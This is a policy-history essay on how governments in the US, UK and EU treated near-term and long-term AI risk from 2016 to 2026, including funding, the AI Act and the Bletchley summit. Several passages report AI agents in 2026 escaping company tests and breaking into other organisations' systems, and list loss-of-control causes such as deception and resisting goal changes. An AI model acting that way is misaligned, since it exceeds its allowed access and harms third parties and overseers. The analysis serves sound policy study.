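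Baum's claim resembles the NSTC's but is more modest. Baum said that some activities address both present-day and long-term risks, and accepted that some technical research interests only people focused on one or the other. The NSTC said that almost all near-term policies would be the same whether or not the long-term concerns were justified. Examples of overlap, however many there are, cannot establish this stronger claim, because a single important exception would still leave a gap in policy.

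Policies for long-term risks would also miss some present ones. Baum noted that racial bias in criminal sentencing harms people now but may have little effect on humanity's distant future, so a futurist might give it low priority. A government that funded only work that addressed both kinds of risk could neglect a serious injustice because correcting it did nothing about superintelligence. Each kind of risk therefore needs some measures of its own.

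Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They thought that research directions, policies and collaborations begun for near-term reasons could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on present problems could learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of those working on long-term ones. A policy that encourages companies to share safety results might improve long-term outcomes, while one that encourages countries to compete for leadership in AI might worsen them.

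For Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, the terms themselves were part of the problem. They separated four questions that people tend to combine:

- how advanced the AI is
- how far in the future its effects lie
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they might be

Existing AI can have effects that last for generations, for instance by changing people's expectations of privacy. But the White House report treated "long-term concerns" and concerns about general AI as the same thing.

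Whether a present-day safeguard still works in the future most likely depends on how capable AI becomes. A good privacy law might help people for decades if the technology stays roughly the same, but it might fail within a year if AI becomes much more capable, because it was written with a weaker system in mind. The NSTC compared "longer-term speculative risks" with "less extreme risks already seen today", which combines differences in time, certainty and severity but leaves out capability.

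The distinction also clarifies older disputes. Prunkl and Whittlestone write that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about when superintelligence would arrive than about how important and feasible it was to work on it already. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody could work productively on a problem so far from present experience. The five problems with the cleaning robot are a good answer to Ng, since researchers could study them without a superintelligence.

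Stix and Maas proposed cooperating without settling the argument, through what legal scholarship calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical step while disagreeing about the reasons for it. This is most useful when a disagreement will not end soon but some decisions cannot wait. Their examples included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different beliefs could support. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group while she wrote the paper, but she stated that it used no information from that work.

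They also warned that if the two camps kept fighting, officials might treat them as rival interest groups and stop listening to either. They cited a public dispute in 2003 between two leading figures in nanotechnology, which turned a complicated subject into a caricature. They saw a better model in the scientists who campaigned against anti-missile systems during the Cold War, who agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. But nuclear missiles already existed by then, and their danger was not in dispute.

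An agreement of this kind works for measures that both sides would accept at the same strength. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about loss of control can both support independent testing. But they are likely to disagree when a measure becomes expensive and only one side's reasons justify the expense. Unlike a general duty to test, the four measures in the table are expensive in this way, and Stix and Maas's proposal does not change that.

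Proposals for addressing present-day and long-term risks partly overlapped in a public exchange in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Four researchers known for their work on present harms of language models, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, replied that the letter distracted from harm companies were already causing. Both sides wanted new rules for AI companies and ways for people to recognise AI-generated material. The institute also wanted officials to track large concentrations of computing power, while the four researchers wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

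### Who paid for the long-term research?

The NSTC's argument depended on investment in research on longer-term challenges, but the record of such investment is weak and hard to measure. The NSTC expected federal spending on unclassified AI research to reach about $1.2 billion in 2016 but did not say how much went to safety, so there was no baseline for judging whether later governments followed its advice.

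In Recommendation 13 of the report, the NSTC said the government should prioritise "basic and long-term AI research", mainly for economic reasons. Private companies spend too little on basic research because they pay for it while everyone benefits, and the NSTC cited estimates that total research spending was only a quarter to a half of the best level for economic growth. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. "Long-term" here meant research that takes a long time to yield benefits, so an agency could have followed the recommendation fully by spending all its research money on making AI more capable.

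The Future of Life Institute had warned the White House about this imbalance. In its submission, included in MIRI's collection, the institute argued that valuable AI products fund research that leads to more products, but that this cycle can leave work on safety and ethics underfunded. If so, increasing general AI funding would widen the gap unless the government reserved some of the money for safety.

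Private donors provided some of the early support. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave about $5.5 million to start a centre led by Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Either sum would have been small for the US government, which was already spending over a billion dollars a year on AI research.

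A clear federal counterpart came only in 2023, when the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The full $20 million was less than 2 per cent of what the federal government expected to spend on AI research in 2016. The British government announced a much larger sum in 2023, £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, but this came seven years after the MPs' report.

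These examples leave out a good deal of relevant work. In 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA began a programme on AI systems that could explain their decisions to the people using them. If the coverage argument is right, at least part of this programme counts as preparation for general AI, because people will find it easier to control a system they understand. The US government therefore funded quite a lot of long-term safety research if the term is defined broadly, but very little in the years soon after the NSTC's advice if it covers only systems more capable than the people inspecting them.

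### AI agents that got out of their tests

Events in 2026 provide a way to check whether policies designed for present risks still applied when AI became more capable. AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. On several occasions, agents that companies were testing reached computer systems outside the test, and some broke into other organisations' systems. These agents were not superintelligent, and people could still shut them down, but their makers had failed to contain them, which is a small and temporary version of losing control.

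Existing law was relevant but fitted the incidents badly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the British Computer Misuse Act of 1990 prohibit unauthorised access to computers, but their main offences concern a person who knows or intends what is happening. If an agent breaks into a computer against its maker's wishes, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent.

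Victims can sue for negligence, but they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care means when testing an autonomous agent. European data protection law normally requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours. That duty falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, so a regulator may learn what the victim lost but not what the agent could do.

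Ordinary computer security carried over better. An organisation can patch its software, limit access and watch for intruders without knowing whether an intruder is a person or a program, so money spent on defending against human hackers also gave some protection against AI agents. This fits the coverage argument. But agents can work faster than people and in larger numbers, so a defence that was adequate against a criminal gang may fail against them.

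The technical ideas of 2016 were relevant too. An agent that tries risky actions on a real network has a safe exploration problem, like the robot with the wet mop. Researchers had described this problem in 2016, but that did not mean that companies had solved it by 2026, or that anyone outside could make them stop testing until they had.

Another gap was harm done before deployment. The NSTC had written that if developers could not be confident that a system was safe and controllable, it "cannot and should not be deployed". This is a good rule for a driverless car, which can do little damage to the public before it leaves the test track. But in 2026 the harm happened during testing, so a decision not to deploy an agent would have come too late to prevent it. The NSTC's research plan had come closer to the right safeguard by listing confinement during evaluation, but as a research topic for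 self-modifying AI.

A defender of the coverage argument could reply that confinement is also ordinary good practice. Security researchers have long studied computer viruses on isolated machines, without needing a theory of superintelligence to justify it. By 2026 the risk of hacking alone justified strict rules for isolating agents under test. But in 2016 no AI system could plan and carry out a break-in of this kind on its own, so the main people with a reason to prepare such rules were those who expected AI to become far more capable.

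## How did the US, UK and EU positions change after 2019?

By the end of 2023, officials in the US, the UK and the EU all treated loss of control of AI as a problem for present policy. Their policies then diverged. The EU passed a law imposing duties on the makers of the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The British government built a respected testing institute but has not passed the law it promised. The US government dropped its reporting rules in January 2025, then signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence with six companies in September 2026.

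### The UK: from a sentence in 2021 to a summit in 2023

The British position changed first, 14 months before ChatGPT came out. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 says that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would mean for the UK and the world. A non-aligned system has goals that don't match what people want. Three years earlier, the Lords committee had used "AI" to mean narrow AI by default.

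Ministers offered no forecast and did not explain why they had changed their minds. The closest they came to a reason was the speed at which AI was affecting the world, which they thought made it critical to monitor progress in "a more precise and timely" way. They promised to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across government, and to work with defence officials and researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes. The list of actions included a date for a paper on regulation but none for either promise.

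The strategy kept the government's 2018 position on regulation, which was that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate and that each sector's regulators were best placed to act. But ministers said it was time to check whether this was still right.

According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), UK ministers announced a taskforce on AI models in March 2023, and in April gave it the job of building up British capabilities and encouraging the adoption of safe models. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress its work on risk. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. Over the same months the government disbanded the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which both dated from its 2018 response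 to the Lords.

In October, the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* described two ways people could lose control of AI. They might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might actively seek influence and reduce human control. The first makes the second easier, because a system that already makes many decisions needs less additional influence.

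Officials also recorded that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and that some thought the subject distracted from present harms. They wrote that many others considered it a real possibility and were concerned that it could be "permanent and catastrophic". The European Commission's expert group had described much the same split in 2018 and 2019 and had concluded by asking for regular assessments, while the British government organised a summit. However, the UK Government stated on its website that the paper did not represent government policy.

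The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed that substantial risks might arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They added that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not.

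At Bletchley, the countries said the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" made understanding the risks especially urgent, whereas in 2016 the uncertainty of forecasts about general AI had helped to justify leaving it alone. The countries were not claiming that loss of control was close. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) reports that ministers and experts at a session on loss of control thought existing systems "relatively easily controlled", because those systems needed human prompting and generally failed when they had to plan over time. Both limits have since weakened considerably.

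The declaration did not commit its signatories to any particular law. Its most durable result was the institute. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists three functions for it: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments and others. The first two resemble what the NSTC had recommended in 2016, but the institute also had a budget and staff.

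### The complaint of 2024

Three months after the summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It called concerns about existential risk (a threat to human life across the globe) "exaggerated" and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

The report contains all three arguments for deferral in some form, as well as the distraction argument that MPs had heard in 2016. The peers thought it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten, but noted no consensus about the longer term. They asked for more attention to nearer problems such as fraud, cyber attacks, child abuse material and discrimination.

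They also had a commercial reason. Moez Draief of the software company Mozilla.ai told them that people who build commercial models often gain the skills that safety work needs. On this view, a country that neglects its AI industry will soon have little to contribute to safety. The argument is plausible for staffing, but it doesn't show that the British government was spending too much on safety. The institute's £400 million was to last until 2030, while ministers had announced £1.4 billion for computing facilities in 2023 alone.

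The evidence the peers heard was less reassuring than their conclusion. Stuart Russell told them that large language models were "a piece of the puzzle" and still lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed that nobody had agreed warning signs for catastrophic risks from AI as they had for pandemics. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It is hard to see how the committee could have this blind spot about disasters that kill thousands and still be nearly certain, beyond the next few years, that AI will not kill everyone.

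The committee was stricter than ministers, however, on catastrophes short of extinction. It wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. It also asked the new institute to publish the engineering routes that could lead to a catastrophe, with the warning signs for each. If the government had followed the whole report, it would have talked less about extinction and regulated the leading laboratories more.

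### A promise of law, and a warning from MI5

The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to the House of Lords Library, ministers repeated the promise in the King's Speech that month and said in March 2025 that a consultation would follow. By December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering specific areas where the government might need to act, "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

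In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee in 2018, complained that the change muddled two concepts. The institute kept one team on controlling AI systems that might resist oversight and another on aligning them with human intentions, though the new name suggests a narrower remit. The government also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to respond to a loss-of-control incident.

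In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of the UK's domestic security service, MI5, brought the subject into an official threat assessment. He spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", a possibility discussed as the "Terminator" question at the Commons hearing in 2016. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood film scenarios, but that it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm.

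### What ministers told the Lords in 2026

McCallum's warning led to a series of exchanges in the House of Lords, published in Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax, who had help with his speech from the campaign group ControlAI, asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed general AI could arrive by 2030. He said that without a shared scientific understanding, the country risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation".

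On 26 January another minister, Baroness Lloyd, sounded more sceptical. Asked about plans to regulate the development of superintelligence, she said people were still debating its definition "and whether it is achievable", according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She said existing regulators should regulate the vast majority of AI at the point of use, with advice from the AI Security Institute.

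Three days later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium. Lloyd offered none in her reply, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She described the institute's tests of more than 30 models, its tracking of abilities that might help AI evade human control, and a £15 million fund for alignment research. She then argued that being a global leader in developing and using AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as a way to dismiss the call.

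Ministers had almost stopped arguing that superintelligence was remote. On 3 February Leong repeated that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). The later estimate came from a backbencher, Lord Ranger, who said that most experts predicted 2040 to 2045, "if at all". Ministers instead argued that there was disagreement about superintelligence, as in Lloyd's remark about definitions, or that existing rules already covered it, through regulation at the point of use.

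Regulation at the point of use suits a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a health regulator can examine the advice, but it suits superintelligence badly, because sector regulators have no application to inspect while a company is still running a system internally. Clement-Jones asked Leong whether the approach gave developers of general AI a free pass. Leong answered that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

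The institute can examine models before release, but Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, told the House of Lords that its testing relied on voluntary agreements with the companies. He opposed a moratorium as unenforceable and asked for a consultation on whether companies should be required to give the institute access. The Communications and Digital Committee had wanted something similar two years earlier, so a peer could take this position without being sure that superintelligence was near.

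Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed a commission like Warnock's on fertility treatment. It would decide what AI ought to do, while the institute studied its capabilities. Witnesses had suggested the same model to MPs in 2016. According to Hansard, Clement-Jones said that his own committee had recommended a Warnock-style approach eight years before, and that "sadly it has not been followed".

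Leong said in February, "We will legislate where necessary". In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill. A government update on AI that month listed no bill for the most advanced models, five years after ministers first said they took the long-term risk seriously.

### The EU: how general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose. For example, it treated a system for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not a spam filter. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many purposes. Superintelligence would have been the extreme case of a system without a single purpose.

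The EU's member governments began discussing general-purpose AI later in 2021. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, they agreed that some of the high-risk rules should apply to it. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted separate duties for foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went further in her annual address to the Parliament that September, quoting a statement by AI scientists and company heads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In 2017, Delvaux's much milder sentence about the survival of the species had not made it past the committee stage.

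The rules were nearly dropped at the last stage. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, arguing that the risk lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology. The British government's point-of-use approach relied on the same reasoning. Two of the three countries also had promising AI companies to protect. In December the negotiators reached a compromise that required all makers of general-purpose models to document them, but only makers of models with "systemic risk" to test for dangers and reduce them.

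Recital 110 of the EU's final AI Act, which became law in 2024, marks the change. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international approaches had identified, wording that lawmakers took from the Bletchley Declaration. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. A footnote in the 2019 ethics guidelines had reported that many people found such prospects unrealistic.

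The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The number of operations is a crude measure, because a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model below the threshold. The Commission can therefore also designate models on other grounds. But officials can check whether a model exceeds the threshold without agreeing on what general AI is, which they could not do with the NSTC's definition.

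A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties, though they may choose another way to comply. Independent experts drafted it. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes the last as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The causes it lists include deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and self-improvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

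The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began five years and three months after the Commission's proposal, and nine and a half years after the Parliament asked for human control over intelligent machines "at all times". Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

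The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when the 2026 incidents happened. The code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, which helps with models they intend to sell in Europe, but a company could argue that the law does not cover an experimental system it never releases.

Von der Leyen also explicitly dropped the argument that general AI was remote. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current one, they thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". Scientists later asked her to withdraw the remark, which the Commission had based partly on statements by the heads of AI companies. The remark was poor evidence of when general AI might arrive, but it showed that official expectations had moved up by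 about 25 years within one seven-year budget period.

Later that year the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the delay became law in July 2026. The timetable for the rules on systemic risk did not change. This has temporarily reversed the priorities of the 2019 ethics guidelines, though the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk uses were late.

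### The US: an order, its revocation and an accord

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit and seven years after the NSTC's report. One of the order's definitions covered models that could pose serious risks to security, for instance by helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyber attacks, or "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Biden said the world would see more technological change in the next ten years, perhaps the next five, than in the last fifty.

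President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold the EU later set, and to share the results of safety tests. The NSTC had asked for voluntary reports in 2016, and the order made reporting compulsory for the largest models. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order did not let officials stop a release, and a later president could cancel it without Congress.

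President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later he issued an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House said Biden's order had burdened companies and stifled innovation. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

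Some officials then argued that events had disproved the fears. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said pessimists had expected one company's model to improve itself and leave all others behind, but that several companies instead had models of similar ability. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent general AI a harmful distraction that had been proven wrong.

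Sacks had a point that if five companies are level, none of them is about to dominate the world alone. But close competition does not make their systems easier to control, and it can lead to the kind of race that Bostrom and colleagues had warned about. A single disappointing release was also weak evidence about what would come next.

Policy in these months was less dismissive than the speeches. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that experts poorly understood the inner workings of the most advanced systems, and called for research on interpreting and controlling them. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much as in 2016, the government funded research on control while playing down the concern behind it.

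The vocabulary changed again in September 2026. That summer, AI agents had broken out of company tests and the heads of leading laboratories had called for a slower pace. On 25 September the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that each company committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

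The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On the day of the signing, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The NSTC had said that superintelligence should have little effect on policy, but now a senior official was responsible for it and it was part of US relations with China. American companies still had fewer legal duties to the federal government over it than in 2024.

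### New evidence or new governments?

A government can change its policy because it has learned something or because different people are in charge. Dates help to distinguish these causes, because an election cannot explain a change made while the same party or Commission stayed in office.

| Change | Who held office | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK takes general AI seriously, September 2021 | Conservatives before and after | GPT-3 and progress in biology in 2020 |
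| UK holds a summit and founds an institute, 2023 | Conservatives before and after, with a new prime minister from October 2022 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| EU adds duties for general-purpose models, 2022–23 | Same Commission | ChatGPT, during the negotiations |
| US requires reports on large models, October 2023 | Biden, in office since 2021 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| US revokes the order, January 2025 | New president | No new finding that the risk was smaller |
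| UK delays its promised law, 2025 | Labour, which had made the promise | US revocation, pressure for growth |
| US signs an accord, September 2026 | Trump, in office since January 2025 | AI agents break out of tests |

The moves towards action in 2023 best fit the explanation that governments were responding to new evidence. Officials in the US, UK and EU had different politics and had not campaigned on the subject, but all three groups acted within a year of ChatGPT's release. Public attention may have mattered as much as the evidence, because specialists could already see much of the progress in GPT-3 three years earlier.

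The American reversal in 2025 came from the election, and officials found evidence for it after they had made the decision. The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in its platform of July 2024, six months before Trump took office and more than a year before Sacks cited GPT-5 as proof.

The British retreat is harder to explain. Labour kept the previous government's institute and had promised more regulation than the Conservatives, so on the election alone one would have expected a stricter policy. The scientific advice did not become more reassuring. Lloyd herself told peers that the institute had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months. Ministers spoke far more about investment and competitiveness, and a British law that drove laboratories away would have had immediate, visible costs. This political reason for waiting could be sound, but it does not depend on the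 danger being remote.

### The case for still waiting

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the most developed modern defence of deferring concern about superintelligence. The two had already argued that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable for policy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in control throughout.

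Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method and using it. Researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, and organisations then rearrange their work around the products. Each step has its own delays. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes can kill, because hospitals and power companies demand evidence before they trust a machine.

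They then question the idea of superintelligence itself. In their view, safety depends on how much power a system has to change the world, and intelligence gives it that power only if people grant it access to money, machines or networks. Organisations already limit what workers and programs can do, through audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. A business would also be reluctant to give great responsibility to a system that had not proved reliable in smaller tasks.

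Narayanan and Kapoor reject the NSTC's claim that fears of superintelligence make almost no difference to what governments should do in the near term. They think some of the policies suited to superintelligence would be the opposite of those suited to a normal technology. Keeping powerful models in a few well-guarded companies makes sense if superintelligence is coming, but if AI is a normal technology, it would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences wherever AI might do harm, such as in computer networks and public health, so that no single failure is a disaster.

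This is a case for delaying strict controls that doesn't rely on rules for today's products being enough. It also gives officials something to do, and would have offered some protection against the agents that attacked other organisations' systems in 2026.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of very rapid AI progress, answered in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They thought AI was already spreading much faster than earlier technologies, because individuals can use it without waiting for their employer to reorganise. They also objected that the most dangerous use, a laboratory automating its own research, needs hardly any spread, because the laboratory is the only user and no regulator or cautious hospital can delay it.

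The second objection is more damaging. The history of electric motors is good evidence of how slowly AI will change most workplaces, but it is weak evidence of how fast an AI company can adopt its own product. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has bottlenecks too, such as experiments that take weeks and computing power that costs billions. How much these bottlenecks slow research is an empirical question, and the companies hold most of the data.

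The essay's reliance on ordinary controls is also open to doubt. Restricted permissions and isolation failed in the 2026 tests, at companies with more expertise than almost any of their customers. Defenders of the essay can fairly say that these were failures of routine security that better practice would fix. But if the best-informed companies do not apply routine security reliably, a policy cannot assume that everyone else will.

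Other experts accept part of both positions. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, told British parliamentarians in December 2025 that he was sceptical about superintelligence, but he rated his worry about it at four or five out of ten (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared beside him, rated his at eleven. Mollick told the committee not to let his five discourage it from listening to "the 11s". He advised governments to watch for harms and respond quickly as they appear, since trying to anticipate them all could make things worse. This works for harms that people can notice and reverse, such as students cheating in essays, but it would not work for a system that nobody could switch off.

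Narayanan and Kapoor found some agreement with their critics in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which members of both camps published in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. The two camps still disagreed about whether very powerful AI was likely soon, but both wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to build the capacity to follow what happens inside the laboratories. They also agreed that nobody should put AI in charge of critical systems yet, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.
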